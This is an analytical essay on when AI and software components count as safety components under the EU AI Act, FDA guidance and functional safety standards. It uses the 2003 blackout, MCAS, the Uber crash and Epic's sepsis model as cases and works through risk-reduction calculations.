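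Under Article 2(2), most of the Act does not apply to Section B. The exceptions are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world testing, and the Act's final articles, several of which amend the sector laws. Those amendments require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for each sector. For aviation, Parliament and Council explain that the Commission should do this without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and procedures.

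The software that decides when a driver may release the wheel, or that warns a crew of a No Entry sign, could therefore be high-risk under the Act while its maker follows requirements set by vehicle or aviation rules. This avoids having two authorities assess the same brake system, but it makes protection depend on how soon the Commission revises each sector's rules and how closely the revisions follow the Act.

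The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Industrial robots and their safety components would otherwise have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. The Commission must now write the Act's high-risk requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, including those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These additions should apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards until equivalent ones exist for machinery.

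Parliament and the Council intend the level of protection to stay consistent with the AI Act. But the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to a learned component in a robot, so if the Commission missed the deadline, only the existing machinery rules would cover the component.

### Critical infrastructure and cybersecurity

Annex III may cover the software in a control room, even though the room itself is not a product in the sense of Article 6(1). Point 2 makes AI systems high-risk if their providers intend them as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This classification does not require a third-party assessment.

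Recital 55 of the original Act narrows the term for these settings. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to operate. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify.

The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the Commission's draft as requiring a safety component to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and as excluding functions that only inform people or optimise the service. Excluding informative functions seems questionable for alarms, because a leak alarm only informs operators, but they will not isolate the leak without it.

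The cybersecurity exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure. The Commission notes in its draft that a cybersecurity component inside a regulated product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property.

Annex III also has an exit that product components lack. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list can escape high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a compliance company's list of the qualifying tasks:

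- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in decisions without replacing human judgement
- preparing for an assessment.

A provider that uses this exit must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database.

### When the rules apply

The amended definition applies now, but the high-risk rules that use it do not. Article 6, including the exclusion and the override, starts to apply together with the main duties:

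- on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026.
- on 2 August 2028 for components of products under Annex I, instead of 2 August 2027.

The rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under Recital 39, a system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. A manufacturer that sells one unit of a lift-door monitor in July 2028 could therefore lawfully go on selling the same model for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

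The amendment does not settle whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. This may matter a great deal, because a retrained network can behave quite differently even if its structure, camera and casing are unchanged.

### Four components

The table gives the likely results for four components, on the assumption that each is new and that the relevant rules already apply.

| Component | Safety component? | High-risk? | Main source of AI duties |
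|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector that stops a robot | Yes, by purpose | Yes, if machinery law requires third-party assessment | Machinery Regulation |
| Alarm filter sold as operator assistance | Yes, by failure, if it handles safety alarms | Depends on the product or plant it belongs to | AI Act, or none |
| Maintenance predictor for a safety valve | Yes, if it is part of the valve or its equipment | Probably, if sold as part of that equipment | AI Act, or none |
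| Intrusion detector on a computer network | In a product, if its failure would endanger people | Possibly in a medical device, probably not at a waterworks | AI Act, or none |

The person detector is the simplest case, because its purpose is to prevent injury and the Commission's draft uses almost the same example. The remaining issue is whether the robot or the detector appears in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, which lists products that need stricter assessment. The list includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A supplier could argue that a network that stopped learning before delivery does not evolve, in which case the detector might be a safety component but not high-risk.

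The supplier of the alarm filter would rely on the exclusion for user assistance. That argument fails if the filter handles leak alarms, because an error could let a leak continue. It fails even if the filter makes operators more attentive and the plant safer on balance, because the failure limb of the definition concerns only the consequences of a malfunction.

Whether the filter is high-risk then depends on where it is installed, even though a missed alarm could injure the same number of people in each setting. If the filter is part of gas-detection equipment that a notified body must assess, the Act applies directly from August 2028. If it is separate control-room software at a plant that supplies gas to the public, Annex III may cover it from December 2027, although the supplier could argue that the filter only informs operators. If the plant makes industrial gases for other factories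 and the filter is not part of a regulated product, neither route applies.

The maintenance predictor qualifies by purpose if its provider offers it for finding worn safety parts. If the provider advertises lower maintenance costs instead, the failure limb can still apply, because a wrongly delayed inspection can leave a faulty valve in service. It is less clear whether the predictor is a "component". The Commission's draft accepts that an add-on or remote service can be part of a product, and safety valves usually need third-party assessment under the EU's pressure equipment law. But an analytics service that a plant buys separately to read data from hundreds of machines may not be part of any of them.

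An intrusion detector in a hospital's infusion pump could be a safety component, because a missed attack could let someone change a patient's dose. In that case, it could be high-risk if the pump needs third-party assessment. At a waterworks, a missed attack could let someone alter the chemicals in a whole town's water, but recital 55 of the AI Act excludes the detector from the safety components if cybersecurity is its only purpose.

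The override may have weakened that exclusion. Article 6(1b) covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, with no exception for cybersecurity, and an article takes precedence over a recital. But it begins "Notwithstanding paragraph 1a", which suggests it only limits the exclusion for convenience and similar functions. Point 2 of Annex III also requires the provider to intend the system as a safety component. The waterworks detector therefore probably stays outside the high-risk category, but neither the amendment nor the Commission's draft resolves the conflict.

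## How components come to be relied on without being classified as safety-critical

A company usually classifies a component once, when designing or buying it. Reliance can then grow for years as staff, procedures and other equipment adapt to the component, often without any decision that would prompt a review of its classification. This has happened in a power grid's control room, an airliner, a self-driving test car and hospitals, although only some of the software in those cases used machine learning.

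### Six routes

Suppliers often describe a product as advisory, meaning that a person makes the final decision. This can be true but offer little protection, because the person may have no other source for the information the product provides. Operators at the gas plant, for example, can judge only the alarms that the filter shows them.

Users may also stop checking for themselves, as air traffic controllers might with a dependable conflict alert. Most checks find no error, so after the software has been right several hundred times, another check feels like a waste of time.

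A new component's good record can lead managers to remove another safeguard, such as a second operator or a weekly inspection. But that record comes from a period when both safeguards were working, so it does not show how the new component performs alone. Managers may also treat the removal as a staffing decision and not consult anyone who knows the safety case.

Reuse can put an unchanged component in a more dangerous setting, as when the fire safety case for a warehouse relied on its pallet-counting camera to detect smoke.

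A hazard that is initially rated too low tends to keep that rating, because engineers analyse low-rated hazards less thoroughly and so are less likely to discover the error.

Ownership can also affect whether anyone notices that operators rely on a component for safety. If the IT department runs the component, its staff will check that the server is up and the software is patched, but they may not know how operators use the output. A safety engineer would ask about that, but may never see a request to change a server.

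### The alarm software in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people. Much of the early trouble was in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control room used General Electric's XA/21 energy management system. According to IT World Canada, one program in that system alerted operators to events with visual and audible signals. It was treated as ordinary operating software, and the grid's reliability rules were voluntary at the time.

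The operators still depended on it. The Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* quotes the official investigators as saying that such operators "rely heavily on audible and on-screen alarms, plus alarm logs" to notice changes.

A bug stopped the alarms nearly two hours before the final collapse, and the operators received no sign of the failure. The lack of alarms was what they would expect from a healthy grid. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* quotes the investigators' finding that the operators "remained unaware" that conditions were getting worse. FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted a failed server that afternoon, and its diagnostics showed the expected programs running. But the staff did not ask the operators, who were still receiving no alarms, whether the alarms were working.

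If the operators had known that the alarms were dead, they could have watched the raw readings more closely and telephoned neighbouring utilities.

The software was conventional. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the bug was in about four million lines of C code. FirstEnergy's spokesman said that it had never appeared before that day and took weeks to find.

Afterwards, FirstEnergy installed General Electric's fix and brought forward its plans to replace XA/21 with another company's system. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) called for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties, and Congress provided for them in 2005.

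It is hard to say how much working alarms would have helped. The task force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy for poor communications, inadequate training and failing to trim trees near its power lines. Alarms would have helped only if the operators had then acted quickly and correctly.

### The hazard rating of MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS monitored the angle at which air met the wing and, if the angle became too high, moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing added it to correct how the aircraft handled in a few unusual manoeuvres. It followed written rules and was not trained on data.

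Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and counter it. Indonesia's accident investigators, who reported in 2019 on the first of two crashes, found that this assumption was consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. US investigators found in the same year that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it, so the test pilots never faced the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off.

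The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled this out, because aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. During development, Boeing also extended MCAS from high-speed manoeuvres to low-speed flight and let it move the tail about four times as far, which was a form of reuse within one project.

In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two aircraft led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The crews were relying on MCAS to stay inactive when nothing was wrong, and Boeing's flight manual did not describe the function before the first crash.

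Regulators grounded the aircraft. The US aviation authority allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counteract with the control column.

MCAS shows why the reliance test also covers the case where a component is silently wrong. The aircraft would have handled less well in rare manoeuvres without MCAS, but MCAS acting on a false sensor reading could make the crew lose control of an ordinary flight.

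### Suppressed braking in the 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing as a self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

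The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then changed its classification of her several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each change discarded her earlier positions, so the software could not detect that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

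At that point a filter that Uber called "action suppression" prevented hard braking for one second, to give the software time to check the hazard again or the human operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow full braking just to reduce the impact. The software instead sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

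The delay was probably a less important failure than the software's inability to predict that the pedestrian would enter the car's path. The software lost far more time this way, tracking her for the four seconds before the delay began. A rough calculation from NTSB's figures suggests that braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed only to about 30 to 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 20 to 25 mph.

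Uber treated its software as developmental and expected it to make mistakes. The safeguard was the operator, who had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017, after a new tablet had made recording easier, it weakened the safeguard by giving both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

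The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the loss of attention that comes from supervising a machine that usually works.

Uber had also set the Volvo's factory collision warning and emergency braking, an independent safeguard, to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic,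 because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at roughly 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian detection was designed to work.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had made the following changes:

- It put two people in each car again and lowered the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph.
- It removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when a collision was unavoidable.
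- It kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, having changed its own radar frequencies and settled which system's braking commands took priority.
- It programmed the software to keep an object's history after a change of classification, and to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere.

The conflict with Volvo's system was solvable, but at the time of the crash Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. Nobody had the main job of asking what would replace Volvo's automatic braking.

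### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it as decision support within their records software, without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

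A 2021 study at the University of Michigan, led by Andrew Wong, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, despite raising alerts for 18% of all stays, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

The model's inputs may have contributed to these results. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already. To that extent, the model's output reflected staff's existing suspicions. If staff began to wait for the alert before ordering antibiotics, the model would lose one of the signals it depended on.

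Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with each system's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new version is clearly better, but at this setting it still missed four in ten cases, and most of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

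The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, following Epic's advice on using the model. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A hospital would therefore need another way to identify those patients.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much the result depends on what researchers count. They tested the unadjusted second version on 31,951 hospital stays in one Boston-area network. When they counted each stay once, there were 6 false alerts for every true one. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and when they assessed predictions throughout each stay, which is closer to what a nurse sees on a screen, there were 24.

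Hospitals often deal with this burden by muting further alerts for several hours after the first, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. But muting is itself a filter. Tuttle and colleagues found that the model was modestly good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients without muting, but barely better than chance with an eight-hour mute. They suggest that an early false alert can hide a later, genuine one for the same patient. Their result comes from one network and has not passed peer review, but a hospital that mutes alerts should at least test the model with muting on, because its staff rely on that version.

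These studies show that hospitals relied on a component without knowing how well it worked. They do not prove that the alert harmed anyone, because none of them measured whether clinicians had become less watchful. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. One hospital's results may also be a poor guide to another's. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites earlier research in which such alerts caught from 10% to 100% of cases.

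In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version for real-time prediction. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### FDA policy on clinical decision support

US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must

- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors
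- display, analyse or print medical information
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the intention is not for them to rely primarily on it.

FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), classifies software that detects sepsis from patient information and raises an alert as a device function. Such software fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive, and the fourth because a clinician in an urgent situation is unlikely to have time to examine the reasoning behind an alert.

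To support its reading of the fourth criterion, FDA cites *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Clinicians may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no alert prompted them. Because of the second error, an advisory tool can weaken a safeguard even though a person always makes the decision.

This policy on sepsis dates back to at least September 2022. Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) reproduces a news headline from that month about FDA's view that AI sepsis warnings should be regulated as devices. The January 2026 changes mostly affected less urgent software. FDA will generally not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A tool that estimates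 a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary medical information can qualify, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

National Law Review notes that this relaxes some positions FDA had defended only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition on the subject. FDA also moved its discussion of urgent decisions and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* describes. The 29 January version corrected two passages that had not been updated to reflect this move. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for emergency alerts, because they remain devices.

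The fourth criterion comes closer to addressing reliance than the EU's definition of a safety component, but it concerns intended reliance. Suppose software gives doctors a ranked list of treatments with all the supporting studies, and they have plenty of time to read them. The software can stay outside device regulation even if, after a year, most doctors pick the first treatment without reading the studies. FDA suggests that developers may need usability tests to see whether clinicians can review the reasoning behind a recommendation, but a test before sale cannot show what habits clinicians at a hospital will develop later.

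The guidance is also not binding. It sets out how FDA interprets the law, and hospitals may keep using a tool for years after FDA has said that such tools are devices. The first version of Epic's model was still widely used nearly three years after the 2022 guidance.

### Which lessons apply to learned software

Only the sepsis alert is clearly an entirely learned component. Epic fitted the first version to patient data with a fairly simple statistical method, and the second version uses many decision trees. The blackout and the MCAS crashes involved conventional software. The Uber car is less clear-cut because developers usually train object classifiers on data, but Uber's engineers chose to discard an object's history, delay braking and switch off Volvo's system, and those choices did not depend on training.

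People therefore come to rely on both kinds of software in the same ways. An operator may trust a screen that shows no alarms whether the program behind it uses written rules or a neural network, and a manager may remove a second operator because either program has a good record.

Failures in learned components may be harder to notice and repair than FirstEnergy's was. FirstEnergy's alarms stopped completely, so a simple check with the operators would have revealed the problem. A learned filter might hide one kind of alarm and show all the others, so the screen would look normal and the operators would report no problem. General Electric could also find and correct the faulty code, which may not be possible when a sepsis model misses a patient.

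Performance also varies more from place to place. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, even though each system had adjusted the model to its own patients. If a hospital copied another's threshold, its alert could perform very differently.

### The hindsight objection

After an accident, investigators trace the events backwards, and every component involved looks essential. FirstEnergy's control room must have run many other programs that nobody had classified as safety-critical and that never contributed to a blackout. On this view, the four cases show only that components look important once they have failed.

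The objection is partly right. Cases remembered because something went wrong cannot show how often unclassified components cause harm, and they can make the software look more important than it was. NERC, the organisation responsible for the North American grid's reliability, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and blames the decisions of people and organisations. The NTSB likewise named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash. It would also be unreasonable to expect anyone to have predicted a bug that had never appeared before.

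An assessor can apply the reliance test without predicting the bug. In 2002, someone could have asked FirstEnergy's operators what they would do if the alarms stopped without warning. The answer depended on how they worked on an ordinary day, which was already observable.

Uber had even more information before its crash. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this, but its software made no allowance for such pedestrians. The operators were Uber's main safeguard, and in the eleven months to February 2018 it caught 18 of them using phones despite its ban, although it checked the videos only infrequently.

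The hindsight objection is stronger for MCAS, because Boeing's assumption about pilots followed industry guidelines and a careful outside assessor might have accepted it too. But Boeing could have simulated a failed sensor and all the alerts it would trigger before any aircraft crashed. The objection is weakest for the sepsis results, because the researchers counted correct and incorrect alerts across tens of thousands of patients rather than working backwards from a death.

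A fair trial of the reliance test would give engineers the original design documents for about fifty components, a few of which later contributed to accidents, without revealing which ones. If the engineers flagged nearly all fifty, the objection would largely stand. If they flagged ten, including most of those that contributed to accidents, the result would show that the test works without hindsight.

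## How much risk reduction a component may be credited with

When a plant relies on a component for safety, its safety argument must include a figure for how much the component must reduce risk. Engineers derive that figure from the accident frequency they are prepared to tolerate. Process plants usually do this with *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). Several companies developed the method internally and described it in papers from 1997, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA from the Originators* (2026).

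### From tolerated accidents to a SIL

The analyst estimates how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the other safeguards fail to deal with it. The safeguard under study has to close the remaining gap:

required probability of failure on demand = tolerated accidents per year ÷ (demands per year × chance that the other safeguards fail).

Suppose a reactor overheats 0.5 times a year, and its owner tolerates 0.00001 explosions a year, or one in 100,000 years. An independent relief valve fails once in 100 demands. With the valve alone, the reactor would explode 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year. A new shutdown system may therefore fail with a probability of at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.002, so it must reduce the risk by a factor of 500.

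IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart, IEC 61511, sort such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). These are the bands for safeguards used on demand:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

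The reactor's shutdown system needs SIL 2, but not every SIL 2 system is reliable enough. One that fails 9 times in 1,000 demands would allow 4.5 times as many explosions as the owner tolerates. Each level also requires correspondingly rigorous specification, design and testing, and it is disputed whether learned software can meet those requirements at all.

Now suppose that the owner uses a learned detector that misses 5% of overheating events, and so reduces the risk by a factor of only 20. The rate becomes 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00025 explosions a year, which is 25 times too high.

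A detector that missed exactly 0.2% of events would not be good enough either, because the 0.2% limit applies to the whole safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), a reprint of IEC's 2003 guidance on IEC 61511, states that a sensor or valve has no SIL outside a specific function. If the shutdown valve fails in 0.1% of demands and the controller in 0.03%, the detector can miss at most 0.07% of events.

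The guidance uses a different table, based on dangerous failures per hour, when demands come more often than about once a year. It also warns against converting a figure from this table into a probability of failure on demand. A learned component can easily fall under this table. For example, a car's pedestrian detector may face several demands a day.

### The cap on ordinary control equipment

Plant operators often want risk-reduction credit for equipment they already own, such as an ordinary control system that keeps temperatures and flows near their targets and may also open a vent when the pressure rises. IEC 61511 lets them count this venting as a safeguard, but it limits the credit to a factor of ten unless they build the equipment to the standard's requirements.

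SIL 1 begins at a risk reduction factor of ten, so without the cap a plant could claim the performance of a SIL-rated system without doing the work that normally supports such a claim. A parallel limit prevents plants from assuming that a control system fails dangerously less often than about once in 11 years. According to IEC's guidance, that limit exists for the same reason, to stop plants from trusting a control system too much when it was not built to the standard.

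Even below the cap, the plant must justify the risk reduction it claims with reliability analysis or performance data. A learned monitor that catches 80% of events can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of five at most, and a monitor whose detection rate is unknown can't be credited with any reduction.

In the reactor example, the learned detector's factor of 20 shrinks to 10. If the owner kept the detector and added a conventional shutdown system, that system would need a failure probability of 0.00001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.02, which is SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. This is probably the most tempting way to use a learned detector, because a SIL 1 system is cheaper to build and maintain. But the probabilities can be multiplied this way only if the detector and the conventional system fail independently.

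Alarms that depend on a human response have the same cap. The operators at the gas plant act on 90% of leak alarms, which gives a risk reduction factor of exactly ten. A filter that hides 5% of genuine alarms lowers the factor to 6.9, but if quieter screens raise the response to the remaining alarms to 95%, the factor rises to 10.3. To claim 10.3, the plant would have to design everything from the leak detector to the isolation valve, including the filter, according to IEC 61511.

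Kenexis, a safety consultancy, describes a limit of two capped items of control equipment in any one accident scenario, so a plant cannot get around the cap by adding more of them. The two must also be independent of each other and of the event that started the scenario. For example, if a faulty flow controller could cause the overpressure, IEC's guidance credits a pressure control loop only if it has its own controller and valve. Kenexis adds that a spare controller on hot standby does not count as redundancy, presumably because it runs the same program on the same readings. Kenexis notes elsewhere that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 also singles out scenarios that need a total risk reduction of 10,000 or more.

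Under the cap, a learned monitor that misses 1% of events in careful tests gets no more credit than one that misses 10%. This may undervalue the better monitor, but its measured miss rate may not hold once conditions change. The drawback seems acceptable for equipment that was not developed to a safety standard.

### Splitting a requirement in ISO 26262

Car makers divide up a requirement differently. ISO 26262, their standard for malfunctions, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers choose the level according to how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver could control that situation. "QM" (quality management) is below A and requires only ordinary quality processes.

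*ASIL decomposition* allows engineers to split an ASIL D requirement between two elements in three ways: B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Each element must be able to meet the safety requirement by itself, and the engineers must show that the two are sufficiently independent. For example, a requirement to brake for obstacles could be split between a camera system and a radar system, both developed to ASIL B.

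Unlike the process-industry method, which divides up a probability, decomposition divides up development rigour. Decomposition does not relax the limits on random hardware failures for the function as a whole, and it gives no figure for how often both elements will be wrong about the same obstacle.

The split into D and QM is attractive for learned software because a car maker can assign QM to a neural network and D to a simple checker. The checker must then meet the whole requirement, and the network is credited with no risk reduction.

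Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) argues that machine learning undermines decomposition, which depends on engineers being able to reason systematically about failure modes. Nobody can list in advance the images a network will get wrong, so it is hard to show that the radar will get those same cases right. The article instead attributes the problem to machine learning breaking the assumption of deterministic behaviour. That reason is weaker, because a network that has stopped learning is repeatable, as Pai points out in his aircraft example.

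A new project led jointly by Chinese and US experts would introduce numerical failure limits. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), Li Bo of China's automotive standards institute wants to start from at most one failure per 10,000 hours of autonomous driving and divide that allowance among the AI subsystems. The division is easy when any subsystem's failure counts as a failure of the car, because the rates add up. Five subsystems with equal shares would each be allowed one failure per 50,000 hours. When one subsystem backs up another, the division also depends on how often they fail together.

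### AI usage levels and technology classes

IEC 61511 and ISO 26262 were designed around conventional equipment. ISO and IEC first tried to fit AI into functional safety in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full. TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its role and by how well engineers can assure the technology.

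The first scale runs from A1 to D. The examples for A2, C and D follow the report's own, and the others are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | Network that stops a robot when it sees a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, with no automated decisions possible | Diagnostic monitor that reports a failing sensor |
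| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Tool that derives settings for an automatic shutdown |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Tool that helps to lay out an operator's display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Controller that changes how often a shutdown system has to act |
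| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Software confined to an isolated part of the computer |

The second scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, they can identify additional requirements and methods to make up for what those standards lack. No adequate methods are known for Class III. Parts of a single product can belong to different classes. For example, the mathematical libraries underneath a neural network may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III.

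At levels A1 to C, Class II technology needs extra requirements suited to its level, and the report gives none for Class III. Existing standards cover level D for every class, because the component is separated from the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the component may keep learning in service.

A diagnostic monitor is the report's standard example of A2, but according to a note, the assessment can change if the diagnosis is critical to safety. Suppose a monitor checks a runway detector and automatically hands control to a backup when it classifies the detector's output as unreliable. The handover happens without human involvement, so A1 seems the better classification.

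AI with no safety purpose falls under Level C if it has indirect effects. The vibration monitor that kept stopping a reactor's main cooling pump would be Level C, because its false alarms raised the number of demands on the backup pump.

The gas plant's alarm filter is harder to classify. It seems to belong in A1 if the safety case credits the operators' response, because that response depends on the filter, which automatically decides which alarms get through. Level C seems a poor fit, even though nobody installed the filter for safety. According to another note, Level C includes techniques that clearly add protection and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable, but a filter that silently hides every leak alarm would raise the rate of unisolated leaks tenfold.

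None of these categories specifies a risk reduction factor, so the engineer still has to determine one. An A2 monitor in Class II, for example, might warrant a factor of two or of fifty.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should turn the report's advice into requirements. The original proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, explains that existing functional safety standards do not fully address AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. Part 1 will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's list of projects, describes Part 1 as something to use alongside the existing standards. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is behind the series.

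Progress on *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* has been slow. According to ISO/IEC, Part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. No part seems to have been published by October 2026. TR 5469 is still the current document, and as a technical report it imposes no requirements.

### Why two safeguards cannot simply be multiplied

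The reactor calculation multiplied the failure probabilities of two safeguards, which is correct only if they fail independently. A learned monitor often does not fail independently of the model it monitors.

Suppose a main model fails once in 1,000 demands, and a monitor that is meant to catch its errors misses 5% of dangerous events. Multiplying gives 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one joint failure in 20,000 demands. But the monitor has to work on the particular events that the model gets wrong, and these are likely to be the difficult ones. If it misses 40% of those, the correct calculation is

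P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the model fails) = 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004.

The monitor and the system it checks fail together eight times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The monitor therefore reduces failures by a factor of 2.5, rather than the factor of 20 calculated from its overall miss rate.

An ordinary test would hardly reveal the difference. In 10,000 dangerous events, the model gets about 10 wrong and the monitor misses about 500. The monitor's total is about the same whether it misses, on average, 0.5 or 4 of the 10 events the model gets wrong. To measure the 40% figure, an assessor has to collect the model's failures and test the monitor on them, which takes longer the more reliable the model is.

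Conventional equipment has common-cause failures too. IEC's guidance gives the example of a shutdown system with a failure probability of about 0.0003, which reduces risk by a factor of roughly 3,300. Installing two of them reduces risk by less than 3,300 × 3,300 (about ten million), because both may be built to the same mistaken specification, one technician may calibrate both wrongly, or cold weather may freeze the air lines of both.

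A common way to estimate the effect of common-cause failure is to assume that a fixed share of each system's failures also disables the other. If that share is 5% and each system fails with a probability of 0.0003, both fail together with a probability of about 0.05 × 0.0003 = 0.000015. The second system then reduces the probability of failure by a factor of only 20, even though it cost as much as the first. According to the guidance, common-cause failure may dominate at SIL 3 and above.

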